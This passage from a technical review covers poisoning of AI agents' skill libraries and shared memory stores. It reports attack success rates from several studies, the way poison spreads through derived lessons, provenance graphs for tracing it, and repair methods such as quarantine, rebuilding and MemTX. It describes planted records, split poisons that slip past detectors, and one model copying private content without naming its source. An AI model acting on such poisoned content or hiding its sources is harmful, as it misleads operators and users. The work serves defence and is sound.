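Some of the fall in SkillX may be legitimate, because it made 264 skills from 65 records, about four from each, and some of those skills may have contained nothing harmful. But a poisoned session record seems much easier to recognise than the skills made from it. An operator who deletes the record before looking for anything derived from it loses the best evidence for finding those entries.

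The judge's verdicts also depended heavily on how a skill was described. In a sample of 30 skills from SkillX, it flagged 36.7% when given only their contents and 10.0% when also given their names and documentation. Someone who reviews a library after an attack should therefore read the instructions and code separately from the description.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether deleting the source records stopped the attack. They ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions.

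| What the agent could use | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| The poisoned record itself, placed in front of the model | 68.0% |
| The skill library, with the source records still stored | 40.0% |
| The skill library, after deletion of the source records | 32.0% |

The attack succeeded on ten tasks (40.0%) directly from the record and on eight (32.0%) through a skill after the record was deleted. The paper's headline figure, that 80.0% of skill-mediated attacks persisted, is the ratio of these two rates. The deletion didn't touch the skill library, so the difference of two tasks may be chance. The result mainly confirms that nothing linked the library to the records, and it is weak evidence for the exact rate of persistence.

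The study also has limits that affect all its success rates. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote the skills, chose among them, acted as the agent and judged the results. Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent selected a skill that their detectors flagged as a violation, and they didn't run the skills against live services. A skill that escaped both detectors couldn't count as a success, so the study can't show how many skills were both hard to detect and harmful. In a small additional check, the model wrote code containing a dangerous operation on three of four poisoned tasks and on neither of two clean ones.

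The test libraries were also unusually contaminated. The SkillX library contained 305 poisoned skills and 51 clean ones, and the agent selected a harmful skill on 56.2% of attack-related tasks and 20.0% of unrelated tasks. Every skill in the Anything2Skill library came from a poisoned record, so almost any match on an unrelated task would involve a poisoned skill. A single poisoned skill in a large, mostly honest library would probably be selected much less often.

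### How often poison reaches the finished skill

Two other 2026 studies show more broadly how often poisoned experience ends up in a skill, but they measured success at different points.

| Study | Skill-building system | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | SkillX | The agent selected a skill that the detectors considered a violation | 56.2% of 32 tasks |
| Ying and colleagues | Anything2Skill | The same | 89.2% of 65 tasks |
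| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | SkillClaw | The attacker's behaviour appeared in the skill's text | 546 of 600 trials |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Trace2Skill | The same | 369 of 600 trials |
| Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison* | AutoSkill | The agent's answer was wrong in the way the attacker intended | 17.9% to 73.7%, depending on the task |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Trace2Skill | The same | 36.6% to 95.7%, depending on the task |

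SkillPoison's headline success rate of 95.71% is the highest of its six results. On the same task, identifying whether two sentences mean the same thing, its success rate with AutoSkill was 17.86%. All the records in that study came from tasks the agent had completed correctly, so an operator searching the history for a false record wouldn't have found one. The lesson became harmful only when the system applied it too widely.

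Zhang, He and colleagues also tested the two earlier attacks, with nine attempts on each system. SkillJack's attack produced the complete intended behaviour in three attempts on Trace2Skill and none on AutoSkill. The attack from Chen, Jiang and colleagues never produced it on either system, although the original study reported 369 successes in 600 trials on Trace2Skill. Poison can pass through these systems, but how often it does depends heavily on the system, the task and the details of the test, so an operator can't safely infer from any of these rates whether a particular poisoned record produced a skill.

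Repetition seems to make a poisoned record more likely to change a skill. In one set of SkillClaw experiments, a single poisoned record among 30 changed the skill in 5 of 25 trials, two records did so in 21, and three did so in all 25. This makes sense for a system that tries to ignore accidents and learn from patterns, but it also suggests how a poisoned skill could reinforce itself. Agents that follow the skill produce new session records containing the same behaviour, and at the next update those records look like independent support from honest users. Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe this loop but didn't measure it, because their experiments stopped after one update. The self-written store demonstrates a similar loop for simple facts.

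Like a backdoored classifier, a poisoned skill can still be useful for its normal work, so ordinary performance may not reveal the poisoning. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20%, compared with 18% for one without any skill.

### Rules that mix good and bad advice

Once a system has combined several lessons, the poisoned part may no longer have an entry of its own. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest examples in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, although they studied accidental noise rather than attacks. They had agents learn from sessions with irrelevant files, distracting instructions, damaged logs, or results from a different attempt, then froze the learned rules and tested the agents on clean tasks. Learning from clean sessions improved the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the method and model. Learning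 from noisy sessions kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain overall.

In one run on spreadsheet tasks, the learner wrote a rule that combined a sensible precaution with a part based on irrelevant material that the researchers had added to the files. An agent learning from clean sessions also adopted the precaution. The agent with the combined rule cited it on 75 of 80 test tasks and answered 56 of those correctly. A similar rule from another set of tasks was cited on 44 of 50, with 21 correct answers.

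These counts show that deleting the whole rule would change what the agent reads on almost every task, though they don't prove that the useful half caused the correct answers. The learning method allowed edits only to whole rules, so it couldn't delete the contaminated part and keep the rest. An operator could rewrite the rule by hand, but would need to know which part came from which session, and the rule's text alone doesn't show this.

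Some methods check new lessons in even larger batches. In one run, the learner accepted all 22 new rules together, including three that the researchers had flagged by keyword search as contaminated. In another, it rejected everything it had learned and ended with an empty store. The keyword searches sometimes make mistakes, so they give only a rough idea of how common contaminated rules are.

A bad lesson may also contain nothing from the original contamination. When the researchers attached a failed result to a successful session, the learner invented a reason for the failure and wrote it as a rule. In one case, a few sessions in a round had the wrong results attached, and the learner based new rules on a general claim about the whole round. All 11 rules in the final store came from that round, and the agent cited one of them on every test task. The researchers could not trace the false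 explanation to any single rule.

Agents also wrote defensive rules. After working with files full of irrelevant worksheets, one learner concluded that agents should not modify any worksheet that the task didn't name. On a later clean task, the agent worked out the correct value but left it in a spare column instead of where it belonged. Agents with no lessons and agents with cleanly learned lessons both solved that task. The rule became wrong once its cause was gone, like an honest client's correction for an attacker's update. An operator who deletes a poisoned entry may also have to find the rules that honest agents wrote to work around it.

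## Tracing which lessons descend from a poisoned entry

Before repairing a lesson store, an operator needs a list of the entries that agents wrote using the poisoned one. If the system recorded where each entry came from, a short search produces the list. Otherwise, the operator has to infer it from wording, dates and experiments, which are less reliable.

### What to record when an agent writes an entry

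The system has to keep provenance for every entry because nobody knows in advance which one will turn out to be poisoned. Tracing needs five pieces of information.

| Field | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Find everything that one agent or user wrote |
| Session | Find other entries from the same piece of work and reopen its log |
| Source type, with the source itself | Tell a user's statement from a web page, and find every entry that drew on the same page |
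| Parent entries | Follow the poisoned text into later lessons |
| Time | Rule out entries older than the poisoned one |

Wang and colleagues recommend much the same list in their survey of agent traces. They would also record how the system produced the entry (by copying, summarising or inferring, for example), how confident it was, and how the entry has changed since. They want stores to distinguish what an agent observed from what it concluded. In the ticket example, the agent observed that the customer did not complain and concluded that merging is safe.

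The software that runs the agents should fill in each lesson's source fields, because an agent that follows planted instructions might enter a false source, and an uncompromised agent might leave them blank.

The parents of a summary are easy to record because the job that writes it starts from a known list of entries. An agent that writes a lesson halfway through a session could have drawn on anything it had read by then, so the system also needs a log of the entries each session retrieved. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day, each session retrieves eight entries, and each retrieval takes 40 bytes to record, a year's log is about 117 MB, compared with the two terabytes of stored updates needed to replay federated training in the earlier example.

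The log has to last as long as poisoning might go unnoticed. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the author's own memory system, which stores four provenance fields with every memory: the agent that created it, the type of connection it came through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes. These fields are enough to find everything one agent wrote, but they don't show which other memories a memory came from. The system also logs an event when an agent recalls a memory, but it keeps these events for at most 30 days and only summary statistics after that. An operator who discovered poisoning after three months would know which agent wrote each memory but not which sessions had read the poisoned one.

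### The derivation graph

Suppose the support agents from the earlier example share a store with six entries. Entry a1 is poisoned, and b1 and c1 are clean.

| Entry | Text | Writer | Parents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Merge tickets that describe the same problem. | Agent A, after reading planted tickets | none | 2 March |
| b1 | Quote every ticket number in the reply. | Agent B | none | 3 March |
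| c1 | Reply within one working day. | Agent C | none | 5 March |
| S | Merge tickets about the same problem and quote every ticket number. | Summary job | a1, b1 | 8 March |
| R | Merge duplicate tickets, then reply within one working day. | Rule-writing job | S, c1 | 9 March |
| L | When a refund is late, look for similar tickets to merge first. | Agent D, in a session that had retrieved R | R | 20 March |

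The derivation graph has one point for each entry and an arrow $u \to v$ wherever $u$ is a parent of $v$. The example has five arrows: a1 → S, b1 → S, S → R, c1 → R and R → L. If $V$ is the set of all entries, the descendants of an entry $x$ are the entries that can be reached by following arrows forward from it:

$$D(x) = \{\,v \in V : \text{a path } x \to \dots \to v \text{ exists}\,\}$$

The records list each entry's parents, so the operator first reverses them into a list of each entry's children. A standard graph search from the poisoned entry then finds its descendants.

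1. Put the poisoned entry in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the next entry out of the queue and look up its children.
3. Mark each child that the search hasn't seen before, and add it to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty. The marked entries, apart from the starting one, are the descendants.

Starting from a1, the search finds S, then R, then L. It never reaches b1 or c1 because it doesn't follow arrows backwards. It processes each entry only once, so it stays fast even in a large store.

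If the store allows agents to overwrite entries, each version needs its own point in the graph. Suppose the rule-writing job later revises R using L. With a single point for R, arrows would run in both directions between R and L, and the operator couldn't tell which version of R had influenced L. Separate points also protect honest work, because if a clean version of R had existed before 9 March, a lesson that drew only on that version would not descend from a1.

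### Missing links

An agent can read a poisoned entry R, finish its task and write a new lesson L in its own words without naming R. If the system relies on agents to declare their sources, it has no record that L came from R, and a search for R's descendants will miss L. Wang and colleagues consider self-reported links the weakest kind, since a model may also cite a passage it didn't use.

Links can also disappear when the store deletes old entries. If S expires and the store deletes its provenance along with its text, R still lists S as a parent, but nothing connects S to a1. To avoid this, the store can delete the text of an expired entry but keep its identifier and list of parents.

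An entry can also influence later lessons through actions that agents take outside the store. Suppose Agent D follows R and merges two customers' tickets. Another agent, which has never retrieved R, later opens the merged ticket and writes a lesson about it. The store's logs would not link that lesson to R. The survey of self-evolving agents by Chen and colleagues describes longer routes of this kind, in which a retrieved memory shapes a plan, the plan shapes a tool call, and a summary of the tool's output becomes a workflow rule. Tracing such a route requires records of tool calls as well as of the store.

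If a link is missing from the record, the search misses every lesson that can be reached only through that link. Without the arrow from S to R, the search would find S but miss R and L. If a system records each link with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the search has a 73% chance of finding a descendant three steps away along a single path, and a 35% chance of finding one ten steps away.

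### Excess links

An operator could avoid overlooking links by treating every entry a session retrieved as a parent of whatever the session wrote, but this would also mark unrelated lessons as descendants. Suppose a session retrieves eight entries, including R, while answering a question about refund currencies, and writes the lesson "Refunds to British cards arrive in pounds." The lesson has nothing to do with merging tickets, but it would count as a descendant of a1.

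Wang and colleagues separate three relations that this rule treats as one. A session *uses* an entry if the software supplied it. A session *depends on* an entry if the agent would have acted differently without it. A new text *derives* from an entry if the agent produced the text by transforming the entry's content. Software can log use automatically, but establishing dependence takes an experiment, and establishing derivation requires comparing the texts or trusting the agent's own account. Even a summary job may ignore one of its inputs, so a list of its inputs shows only which entries the summary might derive from.

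Excess links can spread marks to almost the whole store. Suppose a search returns eight entries at random, each session writes one new entry, and that entry is marked if any of the eight is. If 1% of the store is already marked, the new entry has a 7.7% chance of being marked. The chance rises to 34% when 5% is marked and 57% when 10% is, so the marked share keeps growing. If each new entry drew on only one of the eight and was linked only to that one, the chance would equal the marked share, which would stay at 1% on average. A search that ranks entries by relevance would probably keep the marks closer to the poisoned entry's topic, but agents working on that topic would have the same problem.

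A system can keep both kinds of link, with one label for job inputs and sources named by an agent and another for entries that were only present in the session. A search that follows only the first label may miss affected entries, and one that follows both may include unaffected ones. The operator can then concentrate on the entries that only the second search returns.

### Starting from an entry or from a contributor

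The search can start from one entry or several. Suppose Agent A had also written an entry a2, which another job had turned into a rule Q. Tracing a1 would still give S, R and L. Tracing everything from Agent A would start with both a1 and a2 in the queue and add a2 and Q to the list of entries to examine.

If Agent A is malicious, the wider search is safer, because the operator may not have recognised all of its poisoned entries. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, includes 253 cases in which the attacker spreads the poison over several entries that each look harmless. Tracing only the entry that someone noticed would miss any lessons that descend from the others.

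If Agent A is honest and was misled by planted tickets, the wider search includes Agent A's unrelated lessons but misses lessons that other agents wrote after reading the same tickets. The operator should instead start from every entry that came from those tickets, whichever agent wrote it. This requires the store to record which document each entry came from, not just the type of document.

A contributor may also have been trustworthy for a long time before an attacker took control. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that wrote normally for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content. If the operator can date the change, they can use the time field to start the search there. Otherwise the search has to include the honest period too.

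### What existing systems record

Few memory systems record enough to build the graph. Wang and colleagues rated seven, giving full marks for writing memories to MemGPT, Mem0 and A-MEM, and partial marks to Generative Agents, Reflexion, MemoryBank and LongMem. A system can earn full marks with an explicit, documented mechanism for writing memories, even if it doesn't list each entry's parents. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems offer limited support for tracing where memories came from. A-MEM links related memories, but a link doesn't mean that one came from the other.

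Three security tools did better at checking memories against evidence. Fides and NeuroTaint label untrusted information and follow it through an agent's run, and Agent-Sentry builds a graph showing where the inputs to each tool call came from. According to the survey, such tools recover how the current run used a memory but not the memory's own history, and their findings don't persist beyond the session. They would not be able to trace a lesson that one agent wrote in March and another read in June.

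Wang and colleagues assigned these ratings without an independent second rater, and a new release could change any of them. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain from source to repair, and neither of the two memory benchmarks checks whether an item can be traced to its source. The catalogue therefore gives no figure for how many links a typical system misses.

Missing links are hard to measure because they leave no record. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a system's records with those from a run instrumented to log everything. An operator could also do a rougher check by adding a harmless entry with an invented detail to a test copy of the store. After agents have used the copy for a few weeks, the operator would compare the entries that contain the detail with the planted entry's descendants in the graph.

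### Tracing when nobody kept records

Without parent links, an operator can start by searching for entries that resemble the poisoned one. This works well for copies and close paraphrases. In the example, S shares most of its wording with a1, but L mentions late refunds and could easily be missed. Repeating the search from each entry it finds may turn up more distant descendants, but also more false matches.

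Two agents can learn the same lesson independently, so similar wording doesn't prove that one entry descends from another. A shared unusual detail, such as an invented figure or an odd product name, is much stronger evidence. Some descendants share no wording with the poisoned entry, including the defensive rules that honest agents write to work around it.

An entry whose text hasn't changed since before 2 March can't descend from a1. A later date shows only that an entry could be a descendant, and Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude order in time from their list of provenance relations. The operator needs the date of each entry's last change as well as its creation date, because a job may have added poisoned advice to an old entry.

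A language model can also judge possible links. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on outdated memories. Its system first scans widely for events that might affect a saved item, then has a model judge each pair. In one example, a change in a trip's destination makes a saved train recommendation useless, even though no later message mentions the train.

With a Qwen model, the system rejected outdated information 50.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% when the researchers turned this step off. With a Gemini model, the complete system rejected it 87.7% of the time. The system had no consistent advantage over simpler methods when updates explicitly identified what they replaced. Descent from a poisoned entry is a different relation, so these percentages don't carry over, but they suggest that unrecorded links can be inferred, with reliability that depends heavily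 on the model. Xiong and colleagues report that missed dependencies let outdated information through, while overly broad checks discard useful material.

### Removing an entry and running the task again

The operator can get the most direct evidence of whether a1 influenced S by running the summary job again with b1 alone. If the new summary no longer recommends merging tickets, that advice came from a1.

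One run with a1 and one without it aren't enough, because the result can change even when the inputs don't, as the IBM team's repeated runs showed. If the merging advice appeared in nine of ten runs with a1 and in none of ten without it, the link would be almost certain.

Gao and colleagues ran a removal test on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,227 cases, each with honest background entries, planted content and a later task that the planted content should affect. They ran the cases on ten language models and three kinds of store, with a search that returned three records per task. Without a defence, the models behaved as the attacker wanted 62.6% of the time on average.

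For the removal test, the researchers removed the known poison from the records the search had returned, left everything else unchanged and ran the task again.

| How the attacker stored the poison | Cases in the benchmark | What the researchers removed | Poisoned responses that became clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 353 | That entry | 95.7% |
| Several entries that look harmless separately | 253 | All of them together | 88.9% |
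| One entry that takes effect only in a particular situation | 621 | That entry, in that situation | 92.2% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of the responses that were poisoned before the removal, not of the 353, 253 and 621 cases, because each case ran under many combinations of model, store and defence.

Between 4% and 11% of the poisoned responses did not become clean. Duplicates may explain some of them, since one of the three kinds of store keeps the original message, a note made from it and a summary of the whole episode.

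Copies like these can mislead a test that removes one entry at a time. Gao and colleagues measure how two entries $i$ and $j$ work together with

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much the response changes when they remove entry $i$ alone, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change when they remove both. Suppose 1 means that the poisoned behaviour disappears and 0 means that nothing changes. If the poison needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the two entries repeat the same bad advice, removing either one changes nothing, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The average for the split poisons was +0.176, which fits with fragments that partly depended on one another.

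Repetition is the more likely problem in a lesson store that summarises its own contents. If a session retrieved both a1 and S, removing only a1 might change nothing, because S gives the same advice, and the operator would wrongly conclude that a1 had no influence. The test should therefore remove an entry together with its known descendants and any close copies.

The benchmark also shows that a model can read an entry without acting on it. In tests with defences that screened new entries, when the search returned every fragment of a split poison, the fragments caused the poisoned behaviour in 83.6% of cases. In the rest, the model had read the whole poison, but the poison didn't determine the response. An ordinary entry that a search returns would probably affect the response less often, since Gao and colleagues designed the poison to affect that particular task.

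The researchers knew which entries were poisoned and which task would reveal the effect, but an operator looking for descendants has to test each suspected link. For a session that retrieved eight entries, removing each one takes eight tests, removing every pair takes another 28, and trying every combination takes 255 in total, before any repeats. Removal tests are therefore best kept for doubtful links to entries that many agents use. They also require the original task and enough of its original environment to run it again, which an operator without session logs won't have.

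### A traceable source may still be false

Even if the provenance record for a1 correctly named Agent A, the session, the tickets and the date, the advice would still be bad. Xiong and colleagues say that their system's provenance check records where an item came from "without certifying that the source statement is true". They note that an outdated item may have an authentic receipt while a current one has an unverified receipt.

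They also warn that repetition can make a wrong statement look well supported. In the example store, a1, S, R and L all recommend merging tickets, so an agent that retrieved all four would see them agree. Following the arrows backwards helps show that the advice has a single origin, but the graph links whole entries, not the sentences in them. R has three original sources (a1, b1 and c1), and the operator has to read them to find that only a1 recommends merging.

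A descendant can also contain sound advice, such as the instruction in S to quote every ticket number. The search finds the entries to examine, but someone still has to decide which parts are wrong.

The records may also be unreliable. None of the system descriptions that Wang and colleagues reviewed showed that the records were protected against later editing, so an attacker with access to the log could delete the link between a1 and S. A digital signature could expose such tampering, but it wouldn't show that the link was correct when the system recorded it.

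## Repairing the store: deletion, quarantine and replay

Once the search lists S, R and L as descendants of a1, the operator has to decide what to do with each. All three contain advice to merge tickets, but S and R also contain honest advice from b1 and c1.

The table applies six repair rules to the example store. It assumes that the derivation graph has no missing links.

| Repair rule | Entries that agents can still retrieve | Merging advice | Honest work lost |
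|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only a1 | b1, c1, S, R, L | Remains in S, R and L | None |
| Delete a1 and every descendant | b1, c1 | Gone | The combined versions in S and R |
| Reference counting | b1, c1, S, R, L | Remains in S, R and L | None |
| Quarantine and rebuild | b1, c1, new S, new R | Gone if the new text is clean | Anything useful in L |
| Replay from clean inputs | b1, c1, new S, new R, possibly new L | Gone if the new text is clean | Whatever the system can't rerun |
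| Rollback to 1 March | None of the six | Gone | b1 and c1 |

### Deleting too little or too much

Deleting only a1 changes little, because three other entries still tell the agents to merge tickets. Hiding a1 from searches has the same weakness. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that a filter on the store completely stopped agents from acting unsafely on a revoked fact, but the agents in that test never wrote to the store. An agent that records a decision based on the fact adds an ordinary, current record, as Agent D did with L.

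Deleting every descendant removes all the merging advice. This loses little in the example, because b1 and c1 still hold the honest advice that S and R repeated. It would lose more in a store that erases entries once a summary job has merged them. If the job had erased b1 after writing S, deleting S would also delete the advice about ticket numbers. If a summary merged twenty lessons and one was poisoned, deleting the summary would also remove the nineteen honest ones.

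A store can avoid this by taking merged entries out of searches without erasing them. Anthropic's "dreaming" job has a similar effect, since it leaves the old store unchanged. In the benchmark *MemSecBench* (2026), repairs that removed the poison often failed because they also lost harmless memories.

Rollback to 1 March deletes b1 and c1, although neither is connected to a1, and an operator who found a1 in June would lose three months of lessons from every agent. But rollback needs only a saved copy and a date, so unlike the more selective repairs, it still works when the provenance records are missing or unreliable.

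### Reference counting

Reference counting, a technique from software memory management, is meant to keep entries that have other support. The system counts each entry's surviving parents. When it deletes an entry, it lowers each child's count by one and deletes only the children whose count reaches zero.

In the example, S has two parents, a1 and b1, so deleting a1 lowers its parent count from 2 to 1 and S stays. R and L have lost no parents, so they stay too, and the system removes only a1. Poison could survive even if S had come from a1 alone. The system would then delete S, but R would stay because it still has c1 as a parent, and so would L.

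The rule works when any one parent is enough to justify the whole entry. If three session records each state that a customer's office is in Leeds and one turns out to be poisoned, the other two still support the fact. But b1 supports only the half of S about ticket numbers. In a store that combines lessons into mixed rules, a surviving parent justifies trying to rewrite an entry, but not leaving it in use.

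Scanning the spared entries for malicious content is unlikely to close this gap. *memorywire* (2026) tried it on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The detectors looked for typical attack phrases and leaked secrets, but the poison consisted of plausible false statements. The scan scored 0.036 as a repair, on a measure where doing nothing scores zero.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, a method that combines reference counting with changes to the model's weights. The method was designed for privacy, for example to make a medical assistant forget a patient's record.

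The memory half starts from a set $F$ of raw memories to forget. Let $V_d$ be the derived entries, which are summaries, reflections and items in a knowledge graph. The method defines the affected entries as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(F) = \{\,v \in V_d : \text{a path } m \to \dots \to v \text{ exists for some } m \in F\,\}$$

and removes both $F$ and $\mathrm{Dep}(F)$. If $F$ contains only a1, then $\mathrm{Dep}(F)$ contains S, R and L, as long as the system has filed L as a reflection. The formula doesn't cover a lesson filed as a raw session memory.

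The procedure in the same paper instead starts by adding the forgotten memories to a blocklist that every search checks. The system then follows the graph to the derived entries, marks reflections as outdated, lowers the counts of shared entries, and deletes the entries whose count reaches zero. Finally, it deletes the forgotten memories themselves.

The formula therefore deletes S, while the procedure keeps it to avoid destroying an entry with other valid sources. The paper's abstract gives a third version, in which the method "logically" invalidates shared entries, perhaps by keeping them on record but out of use. Of two operators following the paper, one could end up with no merging advice and the other with all of it. The blocklist wouldn't help the second operator, because it contains only a1.

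The definition of the count is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe it as the number of entries that depend on a given entry. By that definition, L would have a count of zero before any deletion, since nothing depends on it. The procedure makes sense only if the count is the number of an entry's surviving sources.

The weight-editing half deals with what Wang and colleagues call backflow. If the model also learned the forgotten information in training, it can produce that information again and write it back into the cleaned memory. The method therefore cleans the memory first, then trains the model to reduce

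$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F\,T^2\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}^{D_F}.$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error on a set of examples to retain, $D_R$. The second measures the difference between the model's output probabilities on the examples to forget, $D_F$, and those of a reference model with random weights. The factor $\lambda_F$ sets the weight of the second term, and the temperature $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

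A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it spreads its probability fairly evenly. Suppose a model chooses among four answers and gives 97% to the one it should forget and 1% to each of the others. Its KL divergence from an even 25% each would be about 1.22 nats, and training would push that towards zero. The aim is to make the model uncertain, whereas gradient ascent tends to make it confidently wrong.

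Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions with an 8-billion-weight model. After they deleted 100 questions from one dataset, the memory's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 14%, while its accuracy on retained questions went from 54% to 56%. The complete agent still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, down from 89%, probably because general medical knowledge is enough to answer many of them. Cleaning only the memory lowered the agent's score on those questions to 86%, and editing only the weights lowered it to 74%.

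On another dataset, accuracy on 100 forgotten questions was 71.3% with the method, close to the 72.0% for a memory rebuilt from the retained records. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the paper gives identical figures for the method elsewhere, for 1,000 forgotten questions.

All the deleted items were also correct answers, so the experiments don't show what happens to a summary that combines good advice with poison, the case where the formula and the procedure give different results. The weight-editing half is unnecessary if nobody has trained the model on the store's contents or on the sessions that produced them.

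### Quarantine and rebuilding

An operator can quarantine every descendant as soon as the search finishes, then take time to decide what to keep. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full procedure for memories whose sources have been deleted or corrected, or that depend on a software tool that has changed. In the example, it would work as follows.

1. The system withdraws a1, S, R and L from service before any repair begins.
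2. It works out what it could rebuild each descendant from. S still has b1. R has c1 but also needs a new S. L has only R, and a session in which Agent D followed R.
3. It rebuilds S and then R. A language model given only b1 might write "Quote every ticket number in the reply" for S, and then "Quote every ticket number and reply within one working day" for R.
4. It checks each new entry and returns it to service only if the entry passes and every rebuilt entry it depends on has passed too. L stays out of service.

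Rebuilding takes model calls and checks, so the system can also choose which entries are worth the cost. Let $x_i$ be 1 if it rebuilds entry $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ the entry's value, $c_i$ the cost of rebuilding it, and $\lambda$ the weight given to cost. The system solves

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \qquad\text{subject to } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j.$$

Suppose S and R each have a value of 1, rebuilding S takes 4 units of work, rebuilding R takes 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. Rebuilding S alone isn't worthwhile, because its net value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. R has a net value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 but needs S. Rebuilding both gives 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, so the system rebuilds both. A standard graph algorithm finds the best selection exactly, even for many entries.

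The procedure restored few entries when the operator could only delete the bad source. On a benchmark of tool-using agents, it restored 22.4% of the descendants it considered repairable, at 61% of the cost of trying to rebuild everything, which restored 24.6%. On a benchmark of long-term memory, it restored only 5.1%, because many descendants couldn't be produced without the deleted source. When the operator supplied a corrected source, the restored shares rose to 45.1% and 33.1%. In the example, replacing a1 with "Merge tickets only when the account numbers match" would give the system something to rebuild S, R and possibly L from.

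The benefit of rebuilding was also modest. Zhao and colleagues used a formula to calculate a task score that falls when a task relies on missing or outdated entries. After deletions on the tool benchmark, the score fell by 2.78 points with no repair, 1.96 if the system removed every descendant, and 1.60 if it also rebuilt what it could. They did not rerun the tasks, so the score only roughly indicates the effect on agents.

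Operators need to check rebuilt entries, because an entry can look correct and still be wrong. Among faulty replacements that relied on outdated information, a format check alone passed 88.6%, a task-performance check alone passed 29.8%, and the complete set of checks passed none. A poisoned entry can do well on ordinary tasks, so an operator repairing an attack would also need a test aimed at the poisoned behaviour, such as one using two similar tickets from different accounts.

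The results depend on complete links. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in service, and removing 5% left 61.8% in service.

### Repair by record type in MemTX

A deployed store holds different kinds of records, and *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each kind differently. MemTX is software that sits between agents and their shared memory. Each record lists its source, its parents, its type, who may read it, and how long it is valid. New records are tentative until they pass a series of checks. The system then commits them, and other agents can rely on them.

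When someone retracts a record, MemTX finds its descendants and deals with each according to type.

| Type of descendant | What MemTX does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently | L, stored as a lesson |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it for rebuilding from the remaining sources | S |
| Reversible action by a tool | Records that it needs compensating | A merge that staff can split again |
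| Irreversible action by a tool | Records it as a leaked effect | An email already sent to the wrong customer |

MemTX has no separate type for rules, so what happened to R would depend on how the system had filed it. If R were filed as a summary, the system would quarantine it, and it could return in a clean version. If it were filed as a belief, the system would revoke it permanently, even though c1 still supports half of it. MemTX also refuses new records whose listed parents include a revoked one, which helps prevent the merging advice from returning under a new name.

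### Undoing actions already taken

Repairing the store doesn't reverse what agents did while using the poisoned advice. Compensation means offsetting an old action with a new one, such as splitting two merged tickets or charging back a mistaken refund. MemTX can identify the actions to offset because it records tool calls as nodes in the same graph as the memories.

Li and colleagues say that MemTX only records that compensation is due. A person or another program has to split the tickets. MemTX also treats each tool as either reversible or irreversible, regardless of circumstances. Staff might easily split two merged tickets on the first day, but not after an agent has replied to both customers in one message. A refund is easy to cancel until the payment settles. The operator therefore has to review the actions listed as reversible as well as those listed as irreversible.

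MemTX tries to reduce such actions by blocking irreversible tool calls while an agent has uncommitted records. Its strictest mode also requires at least one fully checked record to be available, but that record needn't be related to the action. This protection would also do little about a1, which had passed as an ordinary lesson weeks before anyone suspected it.

### How well MemTX passed its checks

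Li and colleagues checked the repair rule by having a program explore every state that a small version of MemTX could reach. After each retraction, the program confirmed that no descendant was still active and that every affected tool action had an entry marked compensated or leaked. It covered 5,530,160 states and about 10.5 million steps between them without finding a violation. They also ran ten thousand random sequences of operations. The checks exposed a bug in which cancelling a group of writes left some descendants active, and the researchers kept the case as a test.

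This is strong evidence, within limits, that the software follows its own rule. The exhaustive search covered at most four records, three simultaneous groups of writes and ten steps, with two of the six record types, so even the six-entry example store is too large for it. It also checked only MemTX's records, so a compensation entry counted as correct whether or not anyone had carried out the compensation.

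The agent experiments used 90 short scenarios, 60 with a trap and 30 without, which Li and colleagues wrote to test the kinds of failure that MemTX targets. MemTX ranked first on four of the five language models tested, completing between 81% and 96% of the scenarios. On the fifth and most capable model, GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6%, while a rival system to which the researchers had added cascading repair completed 77.8%.

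Only a small part of this test provides evidence about repair itself. Systems with no repair mechanism still scored 0.833 on completed retractions, compared with 0.96 to 1.0 for MemTX. A system that failed 15 of the 90 scenarios would score 0.833, and 15 of the scenarios are about cascading repair, so the other 75 probably had little or nothing to retract.

Removing cascading repair from MemTX lowered its task success by about eleven percentage points. Treating all types of descendants alike did not change task success, but the system lost its record of which actions needed compensating. Quarantining summaries may still be better than revoking them, but these tests give no evidence of it.

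In a harder set of 56 scenarios, MemTX retracted everything it should have in the longest chains, but the agents failed to rebuild the final belief within the steps allowed. MemTX leaves rebuilding to the agents, so quarantine can have the same effect as deletion if no agent or person does it.

Every system also failed every scenario in which an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5 copied the text without naming its source, so MemTX had no recorded link to follow.

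### Selective revocation and replay

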